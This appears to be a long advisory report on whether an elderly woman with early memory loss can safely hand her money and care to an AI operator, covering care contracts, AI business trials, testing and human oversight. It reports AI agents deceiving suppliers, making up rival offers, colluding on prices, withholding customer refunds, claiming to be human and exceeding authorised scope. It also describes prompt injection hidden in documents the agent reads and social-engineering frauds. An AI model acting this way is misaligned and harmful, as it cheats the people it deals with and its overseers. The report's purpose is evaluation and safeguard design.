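The flat fee gives the operator the least harmful incentive of the four. Ruth's trust should combine it with a ban on commissions and on any payment to the operator that depends on her death. If she wants protection against outliving her money, she should buy it from someone other than the operator.

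### Existing contracts for lifelong care

Companies have promised lifelong care for over a century without AI. A continuing care retirement community, for example, has apartments, assisted living and a nursing home on one site. Residents usually pay a large entrance fee and then a monthly charge. Many contracts promise to refund part of the entrance fee when the resident leaves or dies.

GAO describes four types of contract. Under Type A, or life care, the monthly charge hardly changes when a resident moves into nursing care, so the community bears the risk of expensive care. Type B includes a limited amount of care, such as 60 days, and then charges more. Type C charges market rates for all care, so the resident bears the risk. Type D is a rental agreement that usually has no entrance fee.

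In 2009, the Type A communities that GAO looked at charged $2,500 to $5,400 a month at every level of care, while nursing care under a rental contract cost $8,100 to $10,700. Ruth might find it hard to get a Type A contract now, because communities screen applicants' health and most require new residents to be able to live independently.

#### How often these promises fail

Few communities fail. Of roughly 2,000, 24 have gone bankrupt since 2019, or just over 1 percent in about seven years, according to Bloomberg Law's *Life Care Distress Means Senior Risk, Private Equity Opportunity* (2026). If that rate continued, a typical resident's community would have a 2 or 3 percent chance of going bankrupt over the fourteen years in Ruth's budget. The risk is greater at newer communities that have no credit rating.

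When a community fails, residents can lose almost everything they paid. At the Buckingham in Houston, entrance fees ranged from $160,000 to $1.2 million, and some contracts provided for refunds of up to 90 percent. A $109.4 million expansion included a tower that was hard to fill. The community went bankrupt twice, and its buyer planned to replace guaranteed lifelong care rates with ordinary rents. Residents who can't afford the new terms have 18 months to leave after the sale closes.

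Residents of the Buckingham senior living community asked the court to put about $147 million of their claims ahead of the bondholders'. Bloomberg Law's *Buckingham Seniors Lose Fight to Pursue Funds Before Bondholders* (2026) reports that the judge refused to let them sue over it. Under the plan the court confirmed in August 2026, the creditor group made up largely of people owed refunds would recover an estimated 3.2 percent, and bondholders about 56 percent, according to Bondoro's *Buckingham Senior Living Community*. At 3.2 percent, someone owed $500,000 would get about $16,000.

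The loss of care can matter more than the loss of the refund. Joyce and Norman Cooper paid $946,000 to enter the Harborside, a retirement community in New York, expecting to stay together for the rest of their lives. It went bankrupt in 2023, and they had to move to separate facilities after more than 70 years of marriage. Another resident, aged 94, moved to a home that cost $10,000 a month more, according to CBS News' *Their retirement community offered lifelong care and entrance-fee refunds down the line*. GAO reported in 2010 that earlier failures generally had not forced residents to leave.

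Bankruptcy doesn't always end this way. Lutheran Life Communities, a nonprofit whose facilities housed 825 people when it filed for bankruptcy, proposed a settlement that would repay just over $8 million in refunds in full, while most other creditors would take losses, according to NPR Illinois' *Parent company of Luther Oaks could emerge from bankruptcy soon* (2026). But its refund obligations were much smaller than the Buckingham's, so they were easier to honour.

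#### Why they fail

Many communities spend entrance fees on running costs or construction debt and rely on new residents' fees to pay refunds. If the property market slows, older people can't sell their homes to move in, and new fees stop coming in. The Covid-19 pandemic had the same effect, since lockdowns kept new residents out while existing ones continued to leave or die. Rising wages and interest rates also raised the communities' costs.

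A senior living community can be slow to pay refunds even when it is solvent. FOX6 News' *Family gets nearly $200,000 refund from senior living community* reports that one Wisconsin family waited more than two years for a $199,900 refund because the contract made it depend on the next resident's payment.

The law gives residents limited help when a care company goes bankrupt. The federal Bankruptcy Code gives entrance fees no explicit priority, as Bloomberg Law's *Bankruptcy Code Should Better Protect Continuing Care Patients* (2025) points out. Courts generally treat care agreements as "executory contracts", meaning both sides still have duties to perform, according to Mid-Atlantic Health Law Topics' *The Perils of a Bankrupt Continuing Care Retirement Community* (2025). A bankrupt company can usually abandon such a contract, leaving the resident with a claim for damages that may be worth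 little.

State supervision has been uneven. GAO reviewed eight states in 2010 and found that only four either looked at financial trends or required regular actuarial reviews.

Some senior living communities keep residents who have run out of money. WesleyLife, a nonprofit, promises not to evict residents who exhaust their savings through no fault of their own. It spent about $6.5 million on more than 200 people in 2025, up from $4.4 million in 2024, according to Senior Housing News' *How WesleyLife, Masonicare Help Senior Living Residents Stay* (2026). That is roughly $32,000 per person. The money comes partly from donations, and a new AI company is unlikely to have an endowment.

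#### If an operator offers Ruth a lifelong contract

An operator that took Ruth's savings and promised to manage and pay for her care until death would be selling something like a Type A contract without owning the buildings. If she already needed the nursing home, the formula above puts the expected cost at about $915,000, so her $900,000 would not cover it even before the operator's own costs. The operator could still look financially sound for years, because clients pay at the start and the largest bills come later.

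Her lawyer should ask who would hold the money. If it went into the operator's general accounts, she would be in much the same position as the Buckingham's residents. If it stayed in her trust and the trustee paid for care monthly, any one company's failure would cost her little more than a month's fees, but she could still outlive her money.

An annuity could cover that risk with better protection, because state regulators supervise insurers' reserves and, if an insurer fails, state guarantee schemes typically cover annuities up to about $250,000. The annuity that starts at 91 would be within that limit when she bought it. By 91 it would be worth more than the limit, so she should choose a financially strong insurer or divide the purchase between two insurers.

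## Testing whether the AI can be given authority

An operator can offer Ruth a fair price and an honest contract and still supply an AI that does the job badly. Before the AI spends her money on its own, her trustee needs evidence that it has sound judgment, for example that it would review her care if she fell twice at night. The AI must also stay within its mandate when a shortcut would save money, and refuse a caller who pretends to be from her bank. It must still do all of this in year twelve, after thousands of routine bills and many software updates.

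The closest evidence comes from AI systems that run small businesses, because they also deal with money, suppliers and staff for months at a time. But a shop is easier to judge than Ruth's care, because its bank balance shows how well it is doing. A low care bill could mean either good management or neglect.

### Months of running a business

In *AutoVend*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) gave each of five AI models 40,000 yuan and 20 simulated vending machines to run for 180 days. The models chose from 1,372 products, set prices, ordered stock three days ahead and paid for every visit to refill a machine. Each model did this three times, and its score was the cash and usable stock it had at the end.

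For comparison, the researchers ran a simple program that followed fixed rules about stock and prices and finished with about 211,000 yuan. GPT-6.1 Sol averaged 309,000 and beat the program every time. The other four models averaged between 92,000 and 148,000, and none of their 12 runs beat the program, although every run made money. Ruth's trustee should likewise compare the AI with simple automation. Automatic bank payments could cover most of her regular bills, so an AI that handled those bills less reliably would only add risk.

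One good demonstration would not be enough either. Kimi K3's results varied so much that their standard deviation was 46 percent of its average.

The simulation also gives some evidence about whether the models perform steadily. In 13 of the 15 runs, assets grew more slowly near the end than near the beginning, though conditions changed during the simulation, so this doesn't prove that the models failed to learn. In one run, GLM-5.3-Flash tried to send out more units of a product than the warehouse held, corrected the mistake, and then made the same four requests five days later. This kind of failure would worry Ruth's trustee, because an AI that paid a care agency twice every month and recovered the money each time would look competent to anyone who checked only one month.

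#### Real shops

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI safety, has put AI agents in charge of real businesses. One of them, Mona, runs its café in Stockholm. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that Mona makes fewer than ten sales on most days and that the AI often costs as much as the café takes in.

Mona, which then ran on Google's Gemini, managed the setup well. Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, reports that Mona arranged electricity, advertised for staff and obtained a permit for outdoor seating. But it bought 3,000 rubber gloves, and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. An Andon Labs employee blamed the limit on how much text the model could take in at once, saying Mona lost track of old orders that fell outside it. Ruth's AI will build up far more history than a café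 does in a month, so it will need records outside the model, and testers should check that it consults them.

Andon Market, a San Francisco shop run by the AI agent Luna, opened on 10 April 2026 with $100,000. Luna ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, according to The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026). etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026) reports that after about five months the shop had just over $60,000 left and had taken in about $20,000. The AI had cost about $20,000. Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000* reports that the shop was "down $62,000" after four months. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, but both show a substantial loss.

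Ruth can learn more from how Luna treated its staff than from the accounts. Luna approved every request for time off, including some that left the shop with nobody to open it. If it managed her carers the same way, she could be left alone for a weekend. It also posted one employee's salary where the other staff could read it. Andon Labs had to step in several times because Luna did not reliably follow employment law.

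These trials are better evidence of how an AI can fail than of how often it will. Andon Labs designs them to find weaknesses, as its founders told Observer in *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026). They also have no human-run shop for comparison, and many human shopkeepers fail too.

#### How far the models have come

Models have quickly become better at running small businesses. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), an early simulation of a vending machine business, one run of Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed after about 18 simulated days. The model assumed that a delivery had arrived when it hadn't, didn't restock the machine, and sent emails announcing that the business was closing. In Anthropic's *Project Vend*, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's office for about a month in spring 2025. It lost money and at one point claimed to be a human in a blue blazer.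 By December, newer models and better tools had made the shop profitable, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence*.

AI models still have a lot of room for improvement. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a harder version of the test that lasts a simulated year and adds dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who want refunds. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy would earn about $63,000. Claude Opus 5 set a record in summer 2026 with an average of $11,182, about 18 percent of that.

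### Staying within the mandate

Andon Labs also had models compete for a simulated year and told each to make more money than its rivals. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Opus 5 made up rival offers when negotiating with suppliers and broke 11 truces with its competitors. Over six runs, it paid customers $8.54 in refunds, while GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655 and still won. In one run, Opus 5 wrote in its reasoning that ignoring refund emails would save money and carried no clear penalty.

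GPT-5.6 Sol did not behave perfectly either. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that the model proposed a minimum price to its rivals and soon sold below that price.

Ruth's AI will have similar opportunities. It could save her money by ignoring a carer's claim for unpaid overtime, especially if the carer seemed unlikely to sue. The carer would lose her wages, and Ruth might lose a good carer or face a legal claim. Ruth's mandate should forbid the AI from lying to other people or withholding what she owes them, and testers should check that it obeys when nobody appears to be watching. Clear wording can help, as in another test described by TechRepublic, where an explicit instruction against coercion reduced the worst behaviour of every model tested.

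A good result on one test does not guarantee good behaviour on another. Five days before Andon Labs published its results, Anthropic reported that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deception among its recent models, according to TechFeed. The two companies used different tests. Andon Labs' co-founder Lukas Petersson argues that nobody has established that models can reliably distinguish a simulation from real work, so he rejects the defence that a model misbehaves only because it detects that it is in a simulation.

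A model's passing a test also doesn't show that the next version would pass. In May, Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.8 had largely dropped the deceptive tactics of earlier models, although it earned less. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* then found those tactics again in another Claude model, which lied to a supplier about a competing quote. If Ruth's operator had switched from the first model to the second, her trustee could have learned little about the new model from a test of the old one.

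Developers sometimes act on such results themselves. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

### Resisting fraud

People have repeatedly talked AI shopkeepers into losing money. Anthropic's employees persuaded the first version of the company's office shop to sell them tungsten cubes at a heavy loss, and The Decoder reports that manipulation remained a problem after the shop became profitable. Wall Street Journal reporters manipulated the AI running a vending machine in their newsroom into giving away everything it had, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

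The newsroom trial also had a second AI acting as chief executive. Futurism reports that the business was still ruined by its spending, which included a PlayStation 5 and a live fish. Ruth's trustee should therefore not assume that a second AI will stop the first from being fooled.

The reporters and employees were playing a game, and the sums were small. Someone trying to steal $900,000 would prepare more carefully. They might spend months making friendly phone calls, or copy a real invoice from Ruth's care agency and change only the account number.

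A swindler can also target the AI without speaking to it. The AI's instructions are text, and so are the emails, invoices and web pages it reads, so a swindler can hide a command in something the AI will read for its work. For example, a line in a care home's brochure might tell it to send Ruth's bank details to a certain address. An AI might follow such a planted instruction, although a human bookkeeper would find it odd.

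Stories of people tricking an AI show that the danger is real, but not how often the AI fails. To measure that, testers would need to try many different tricks many times, mixed in with genuine requests. They should also test the whole arrangement, including the bank's controls, because a swindler who fools the AI still doesn't get the money if the bank pays only approved accounts.

### Knowing the law and following it

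*Large Language Models as Fiduciaries* (Nay, 2023) describes an early test of whether language models understand a fiduciary's duties. John Nay, who now runs Norm Ai, started with more than 18,000 American court opinions that mentioned a breach of fiduciary duty and narrowed them to just over 500. He used a language model to divide each case into steps, each recording the situation, what somebody did, and whether the court approved. He then gave models the situation and the action and had them predict the court's view.

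Guessing would score about 50 percent. A small model from 2020 scored 27 percent, perhaps partly because it could also answer "unsure", which never counted as correct. Two later models scored 73 and 78 percent.

The model that scored 78 percent had also written the answer key, which paralegals had not yet checked. In Nay's printed example, several of the bank's failings are only the plaintiffs' allegations. All three models are long out of date, so Ruth's trustee cannot use their scores to judge a current system.

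Since then, much of the testing has shifted from models' knowledge to their behaviour. In the vending competition, Opus 5 identified price fixing as a possible violation of the Sherman Act, a central American competition law, but later proposed similar arrangements anyway. A model could therefore do very well on Nay's test and still breach its duties when doing so was profitable.

#### Judgment about money and treatment

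Nay also gives an imagined example that would make a good test of financial judgment. A woman tells an AI to maximise her expected wealth at retirement, and it takes enormous risks. The designers change the goal to maximising the chance of a comfortable minimum. The AI now makes her rich on paper, but she cannot sell the investments without destroying most of their value.

Nay suggests adding an instruction to act as Ruth's fiduciary. His experiment measures predictions about courts, not investment decisions, so it does not test whether this would work. Ruth's testers could test it by giving the AI a portfolio large enough to last until she is 95 but with too little cash for next month's nursing-home bill. The AI should notice the shortfall without a hint.

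Medical advice needs separate tests, even though Ruth's agent makes the decision. The AI might accurately predict which treatment she would choose but overlook that a new drug reacts badly with one she already takes. Testers should also withhold an important fact, such as her kidney disease, to see whether the AI asks about it or answers confidently without it.

### The arithmetic of repeated decisions

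METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates the length of task that a model has a 50 or 80 percent chance of completing, measured by the time a skilled human would need. These estimates are useful for tracking progress, but they are little help in judging whether Ruth can rely on an AI.

Most of Ruth's decisions are short, so a good model should succeed much more than 80 percent of the time. The measurement doesn't show whether it would succeed 99 percent of the time or 99.99 percent, a difference that would mean many more failures over the years. It also counts a failure that a programmer can fix by running the software again the same as one that can't be undone, such as the sale of Ruth's home.

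Suppose the AI makes 20 consequential decisions a month for 14 years, or 3,360 in total. If each decision has a 99.9 percent chance of being right, and errors are independent, the chance of making no errors is 0.999^3360, or about 3.5 percent.

| Reliability of each decision | Expected errors in 14 years | Chance of no errors |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 672 | Practically zero |
| 99% | 34 | Practically zero |
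| 99.9% | 3.4 | 3.5% |
| 99.99% | 0.3 | 71% |
| 99.999% | 0.03 | 97% |

Many of those errors would do little harm. If the AI pays the electricity bill late, Ruth owes a small charge. But if one decision in 50 cannot be reversed, the AI will make about 67 such decisions in 14 years, and at 99.9 percent reliability there is a 6 or 7 percent chance that it gets at least one wrong. A human could make all of these decisions instead, at a rate of about five a year. Of the protections available, this one takes the least work, and Ruth's mandate already reserves decisions about her treatment and the sale of her home for humans.

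#### How much a trial can prove

An AI that makes no errors in a trial may still have a fairly high error rate. If it makes 120 correct decisions in six months, its true error rate could still be as high as about 2.5 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. At that error rate and the same pace of decisions, it would make more than 80 errors in 14 years.

To show 99.9 percent reliability at the same confidence level, the AI would need to make about 3,000 decisions in a row without an error. At 20 decisions a month, that would take twelve and a half years, and Ruth would be 90 by then. Testers must therefore rely heavily on simulated cases, which are quicker to run but less realistic.

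#### Errors with a shared cause

The calculation holds only if one error does not make another more likely, but an AI's errors often share a cause. If a software update makes the AI misread a care agency's new invoice, it will probably misread the next one too. In AutoVend, Kimi K3 bought the same bundle of 21 products six times in one run. The bundle included products that weren't selling, and the warehouse already held more than 2,000 units of one of them.

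The same average number of errors can involve very different risks. Suppose a fault causes 67 bad decisions for one client in 20 and none for everybody else. The average is still about 3.4 errors per client, and a client's chance of having no errors rises from 3.5 to 95 percent, but an unlucky client might lose most of her savings before anyone notices.

Errors with a shared cause also make a second AI less useful as a check on the first. If each AI misses 1 percent of frauds independently, one fraud in 10,000 gets past both, but if they run on the same model and miss the same frauds, one in 100 does. A checker built on a different model should help, though models trained on similar text may still miss some of the same frauds. A monthly spending limit caps the combined loss from a series of errors, whatever their cause.

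### A staged test

Ruth's trustee can give the AI authority gradually. Someone independent of the operator should write and score the tests, and the operator should not see the cases beforehand. Nay took a similar precaution by using court data that was not on the internet, so the models could not have memorised the answers.

The pass marks below are illustrative. They are not an industry standard, and a trustee with less money at risk might accept lower ones.

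| Stage | What happens | Illustrative pass mark | Signs of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past cases, one month | The AI decides 300 real cases with names removed, and 3,000 computer-generated payment requests | It agrees with professional fiduciaries in 95% of the cases where they agree with each other, makes no serious error, and never exceeds a fixed limit | It changes its answer when the wording changes; it invents facts; it doesn't ask when information is missing |
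| Simulated emergencies, one month | Testers stage falls, heating failures, market crashes and 1,000 attempted frauds | It makes no fraudulent payment, pays 98% of genuine bills on time, and reports every danger to life at once | It obeys a planted instruction; it treats silence as consent; it blocks so much that Ruth goes without care |
| Recommendations only, six months | The AI recommends, and the trustee or health-care agent decides | Of about 120 recommendations, humans find no more than two materially wrong and none that would have caused lasting harm | It repeats a corrected mistake; it leaves out reasons against its advice; it favours companies connected with the operator |
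| Small limits that widen, nine months | The AI pays bills of up to $200 for three months, then $1,000 for six, before it gets the full $3,500 | It makes no payment outside its authority and no uncorrected error above $100 | It splits a bill to get under the limit; it hides or explains away an error; complaints from carers increase |

#### Past cases

Two professional human fiduciaries should independently answer each of the 300 cases. Where they disagree, there may be no single right answer, and the AI should usually refer the case to a human. Tom's request for $2,500 to repair his car would be a good case to include.

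A computer can score the 3,000 payment requests because they test only whether the AI obeys fixed limits, not its judgment. If the AI never breaks a limit, the testers can be 95 percent confident that it would break one in fewer than 1 in 1,000 similar requests. Slight variations on one invoice would not count as separate tests.

#### Simulated emergencies

The testers must measure missed payments as well as fraud, because an AI that refused every request would never pay a swindler. In AutoVend, Claude Sonnet 5.5 wasted the least stock of any model, but its machines were completely empty about a quarter of the time.

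They should also simulate a few emergencies happening at once. For example, Ruth's heating fails on a January night, her trustee does not answer, and a man who says he is an engineer asks for payment in advance. The AI has to get her warm without just taking his word for it and paying him. At least one simulation should cover all 14 years, with rising prices, a change of care agency and a slow decline in Ruth's memory, to test whether the AI can still find and follow an instruction from the first year.

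#### Recommendations only

For about a third of the decisions, the trustee and health-care agent should write down their own answer before they see the AI's. Otherwise they may defer to it, and the trial would measure their trust in the AI instead of its accuracy.

Ruth should take part too, because she knows her wishes better than anyone else and, at 78, can still say when the AI has misunderstood her. The programme takes about 17 months and she has early memory loss, so she has good reason to start soon.

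#### Small limits that widen

The bank should enforce each limit so that a fault in the AI cannot remove it. With a cap of $200 on single payments and $500 on the monthly total, Ruth can lose at most $500 in a month. At the mandate's full limits she can lose up to $6,500, which would hurt but not ruin her.

After a serious error, the AI should go back to making only recommendations until someone has found the cause. A new underlying model should repeat the tests on past cases and emergencies, then spend a shorter period making recommendations, before it pays anything. This would make frequent updates expensive, so the operator's contract should state who pays for the retesting. Checks must continue after the AI has full authority.

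### What months of testing cannot show about decades

Even a perfect result would apply only to one version of the AI, working for Ruth while she can still correct it. Ten years later, the operator will probably have replaced the model several times, and Ruth may no longer notice when it misunderstands her.

A 14-year simulation can test whether an AI keeps track of a long history, but it contains only the events that its designers thought of. It cannot include a fraud that nobody has invented yet or a change to Medicaid that Congress has not passed. Chatbots came into wide use only at the end of 2022, so no system of this kind has been in general use for even five years.

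Past failure rates may also mislead when other people change their behaviour. Once thousands of older people use the same AI, a trick that fools it for one person can be used against all of them, and criminals have much more reason to look for it. So the 1,000 frauds in the test are not a random sample of the ones Ruth will face at 90.

If the AI passes, the trustee can reasonably let it make reversible decisions for a limited period, perhaps a year. More years of good performance would justify higher limits on routine bills, but not letting the AI make irreversible decisions alone. Those are rare, and Ruth might die before the AI had made enough of them to show it was reliable.

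## Human oversight and the person's power to stop the AI

Ruth is the best judge of whether the AI serves her well, but her illness will gradually take that judgment away. At 78 she can notice that a carer's bill has doubled and tell the operator to sort it out, but at 86 she may not know what the bill is for. Someone else must then check the AI for her, and another person must check their work, because she can't do that either.

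American courts have long dealt with this problem. A guardian or conservator has wide powers over an adult who often cannot complain, and the court supervises mainly by reading the guardian's reports. Ruth would be in much the same position if an operator and its AI sent those reports.

### The record of guardianship

Nobody knows how many guardians abuse the people in their charge. GAO's *Elder Abuse* (2016) attributes this to a lack of data on the numbers of guardians serving older adults, older adults with guardians, and cases of abuse. Court officials and other organisations told GAO that financial exploitation seemed to be one of the most common kinds of abuse.

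GAO's *Incapacitated Adults* says that in 2010 GAO investigators identified hundreds of allegations of abuse, neglect and exploitation by guardians, from 45 states and the District of Columbia, over twenty years. In 20 cases they examined, guardians had stolen or improperly obtained $5.4 million from 158 people, or about $34,000 each. These cases were picked from allegations, so they can't show how common theft is.

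The evidence about supervision is firmer. New York guardians must file their first accounts within 90 days. According to Newsday, Jean Callahan and Raquel Romanick of Hunter College's Brookdale Center for Healthy Aging reviewed only unsealed cases, in 14 counties. They found that first accounts were on average 111 days late in Nassau County and 162 days late in Suffolk County. They found no accounts at all in 22 percent of Nassau files and 29 percent of Suffolk files. A missing account doesn't prove that money is missing, but it does mean that the judge had no account to review.

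Even when accounts arrive, they may not help much. *Guardianship of Adults* (Minnesota Office of the Legislative Auditor, 2025) found the state's oversight of adult guardianship inadequate. Courts there rely mainly on yearly reports in which guardians themselves describe the person's condition, and the audit found that these reports have limited value for monitoring. The courts have since sped up complaint investigations but have not made guardianship training compulsory for judges.

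Other states have similar gaps. The Miami Herald reported that Florida auditors found the responsible office had virtually no method for overseeing 566 professional guardians, four years after an earlier audit had reached similar conclusions. Texas has a dedicated monitoring office, which reported its concerns to the courts, but *The Guardianship Program at the Office of Court Administration* (Texas State Auditor's Office, 2024) recommends that it also check whether the courts fixed the problems. These audits measure procedures, so they don't show how many people came to harm. The National Center for State Courts' *Guardianship Monitoring Survey Report* found that courts respond very differently to late reports, though most of its roughly 500 responses came from a few states.

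An AI could fix the late reporting by sending a complete account on the first of every month for fourteen years. But Ruth's trustee would still be reading a report written by the system being supervised, and people are less likely to suspect a neat, punctual report than a late one.

### The 2017 Act

The Uniform Guardianship, Conservatorship, and Other Protective Arrangements Act is the Uniform Law Commission's attempt to fix these problems. Kansas brought its version into force on 1 January 2026, according to the Kansas Legislature's *Uniform Adult Guardianship and Protective Proceedings Jurisdiction Act* (2025). A bill to adopt it in Hawaii, the Hawaii House of Representatives' *Relating to the Uniform Guardianship, Conservatorship, and Other Protective Arrangements Act* (2023), sets out the rules for conservators:

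- Within 60 days, the conservator files an inventory and a plan with a budget and expected fees. The person and others who receive the plan can object to it.
- Each year, the conservator files accounts that disclose any business relationship with the people they paid and any significant gift from a supplier. The court must review these accounts, and may send an examiner to interview the person.
- A conservator who does the job for a living must provide a bond, a guarantee that pays if they steal, or a similar safeguard. For Ruth's $900,000 the bond would normally cover that sum plus a year's income. Licensed trust institutions are exempt.
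- The conservator needs the court's specific permission to sell the person's home.
- Anyone interested in the person's welfare can ask the court to keep them informed, so Ruth's neighbour Tom could do this.

Kohn and English, who led the drafting of the Act, explain the thinking behind it in *Protective Orders and Limited Guardianships*. Under earlier laws, judges were supposed to prefer limited orders, but they mostly didn't. In a 2014 survey of 4,000 files from ten Iowa counties, only 1 percent of adult guardianships were limited. In the District of Columbia, at least 84 percent of the guardianships that courts granted to people with intellectual and developmental disabilities from 2015 to 2017 were full and permanent. One reason is that a full order took less work, because the judge could grant every power in one sentence. Under the Act, a full order takes more work than a limited one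 because it requires extra findings.

It also lets a judge authorise one transaction or treatment without appointing a guardian. The Kansas Judicial Council gives the sale of a house as an example. Kohn and English expect courts to like these orders partly because they need no continuing supervision. The lack of supervision is also a drawback for someone as isolated as Ruth, because no one from the court would check how the sale turned out.

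It is still unclear whether the Act improves supervision, because the Iowa and District of Columbia figures describe practice under older laws. The Act's rules also bind conservators, not trustees, and Ruth put her house in a trust to stay out of court. She therefore loses the requirement that a judge approve the sale of her home, unless her lawyer writes a similar protection into the trust document.

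### The AI proposes selling Ruth's house

Suppose Ruth is 84 and has gone into a nursing home to recover from a broken hip. She has savings and a $400,000 house, which costs $1,000 a month to keep empty. After three weeks, the AI concludes from her hospital notes that she will never live at home again. A company that buys houses for cash offers $350,000 if the trust accepts within ten days. The AI recommends accepting, because the money would pay for another three and a half years of nursing care.

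The AI has not spoken to Ruth's physiotherapist, who thinks she could go home in three months. Ruth says every day that she wants to. Waiting would cost $3,000. Accepting the offer would mean losing the house, and an ordinary sale would bring in $30,000 more, even after a 5 percent agent's commission.

Under Ruth's mandate, her trustee decides whether to sell. If the trustee is busy and usually agrees with the AI, the sale could go through in an afternoon.

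#### A human co-trustee

When a trust has two trustees, American law generally requires both to agree, so one trustee can't carelessly sell the house alone. Each must also take reasonable care to prevent a serious breach by the other. A co-trustee would probably question the sale price. But each might assume that the other had checked the medical facts, and a court would have to settle any long disagreement.

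#### A trust protector

A protector with a veto could block the sale, and one with the power to dismiss the operator could do so if the AI kept making bad proposals. Neither power helps if the protector hears about the sale after it closes. The trust should require 30 days' written notice to the protector before anyone sells the home. It should also state that the protector is a fiduciary, because the uniform law on directed trusts doesn't impose fiduciary duties on someone whose only power is to remove a trustee.

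#### Two-person approval

Ruth's trust could require both her trustee and her health-care agent to sign off on decisions that are hard or impossible to reverse, such as selling the home, making a large gift or buying an annuity. The second check adds little if both people read only the AI's summary, as with two AIs that run on the same model. So the health-care agent should speak to the people treating Ruth, and the trustee should get a valuation that the AI did not arrange. The ten-day offer might lapse while they do this. That would do no harm here, but a delay could sometimes lose Ruth a good buyer.

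#### Spending limits at the bank

The bank's limits would not stop this sale, because a sale brings money in. Once the $350,000 is in the account, they would still limit the AI's spending to $6,500 a month. To protect the house itself, the trustee must keep control of the signature on the deed, including any electronic signature. In England, the owner can also ask the Land Registry to enter a restriction that blocks registration of a sale unless a stated condition is met.

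#### Independent accounts

An accountant who gets statements directly from the bank, rather than through the AI, can compare the price the trust received for the house with what the house was worth. This would expose the low price, though perhaps not until ten months after strangers had moved in. The accountant can also check for red flags that some courts watch for, which according to GAO include unusually high fees and excessive spending on vehicles or dining. But the accountant couldn't learn from the accounts that Ruth wanted to go home.

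#### An advocate who visits

An advocate who saw Ruth twice a month would hear her ask to go home and could talk to the physiotherapist. No other safeguard on the list would reliably reveal Ruth's wish or what the physiotherapist knows. The advocate needs the right to see Ruth alone, read the AI's full log, and suspend any irreversible decision for 30 days. An advocate would be less likely to spot a clever theft, and might grow too friendly with the staff to criticise them.

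Similarly, English law normally requires a public body to appoint an independent mental capacity advocate if it plans to move a person who lacks capacity into long-term accommodation and there is no suitable friend or relative to consult.

#### Access to a court

A judge could stop the sale and order the trustee to explain it. But courts don't normally supervise a trust until someone asks, and Ruth may be unable to ask, so her trust should name the advocate and the protector as people who may apply to the court at the trust's expense. Her lawyer must check whether state law also gives them that right.

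If a judge considered the sale, the Act's test for conservators would be a sensible guide. Under that test, the judge would look primarily at what Ruth would decide, and also at her needs, life expectancy and existing plans.

The costs below are illustrative and assume $150 an hour for everyone's time.

| Safeguard | Yearly cost | Effect on the house sale |
|---|---|---|
| Co-trustee, three hours a month | $5,400 | Probably questions the price |
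| Protector, eight hours a year | $1,200 | Can veto it, if told in time |
| Two-person approval, five decisions a year | $1,500 | Stops it if each person checks separately |
| Bank limits | Little or nothing | None, but protects the proceeds |
| Independent accounts, fifteen hours | $2,250 | Finds the low price afterwards |
| Advocate, two one-hour visits a month | $3,600 | Learns that she may recover and wants to go home |
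| Court | Nothing until needed, then possibly more than the $30,000 at stake | Can stop it, if someone asks |

These safeguards would cost Ruth about $14,000 a year, a large addition to the $40,000 she withdraws while living at home. She could drop the co-trustee first, since two-person approval covers the biggest decisions, which would cut the cost to about $8,600. Even then, watching the AI would cost more than the AI's $5,700 flat fee. If she can afford only one human safeguard besides her trustee and health-care agent, it should be the advocate.

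### Can Ruth dismiss the AI?

While Ruth has capacity, she can revoke her trust or tell her trustee to end the operator's contract. Most states require the same mental capacity to revoke a living trust as to make a will. She must broadly understand what she owns, who might expect to inherit it, and what the change would do.

Once she falls below that standard, her revocation of the trust has no legal effect. Her financial agent can revoke it only if her documents allow it, and under the 2017 Act a conservator needs the court's specific permission. She could therefore want to remove the AI but have no legal power to do so.

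#### Who decides that she has lost capacity

The trust document should say how to decide whether Ruth can still dismiss the operator. A common method is to require written opinions from two doctors. The operator shouldn't choose either doctor, because it would keep Ruth as a client if they found that she could no longer dismiss it. The AI shouldn't choose the evidence either. It could pick the five conversations out of 200 in which Ruth was most muddled, and mislead the doctors with accurate quotations. The doctors should be able to read the whole log.

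Ruth also needs a way to contest a finding of incapacity. Her trust could copy the 2023 model Act on health-care decisions, which lets a patient object to such a finding. The finding then generally needs confirmation from a second professional or a court, except in an emergency.

If the dispute leads to a guardianship case, the 2017 Act gives her several protections. The court sends a visitor, who must report what she can do alone, what she can do with help, and what she cannot do. The judge must hold the hearing where she can attend, in the nursing home if necessary. In Kansas, the court appoints a lawyer for her whether or not she can pay, and the lawyer follows her wishes (National Coalition for a Civil Right to Counsel, 2025). She can later ask informally for the guardianship to end. If there is some initial evidence that she no longer needs it, the court must end it unless someone proves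 that she does.

In England, anyone who claims that Ruth lacks capacity must show that, more likely than not, she cannot understand, remember or weigh the relevant information, or cannot communicate a choice. An unwise decision is not enough to show this, so she could dismiss a good AI because she disliked its voice.

#### Telling an objection from confusion

Suppose Ruth says, "That machine stole my purse," when the purse is in her drawer. The accusation is false, but it might be her way of saying that she no longer controls her money, and she may be right. The advocate should check the facts of any such accusation first, because people with dementia do get robbed.

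Then the advocate should find out whether the objection lasts. If Ruth says the same thing on different days, to different people, with the AI out of the room, it is probably more than a passing mood. A sudden change over a day or two can come from an infection or a new drug, so a doctor should see her. It also helps to ask what she wants to happen. She may be content for the AI to pay the electricity bill and only want it to stop talking to her at breakfast.

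The advocate should ask who else wants the AI gone. A carer who plans to steal from Ruth would have good reason to persuade her to switch it off.

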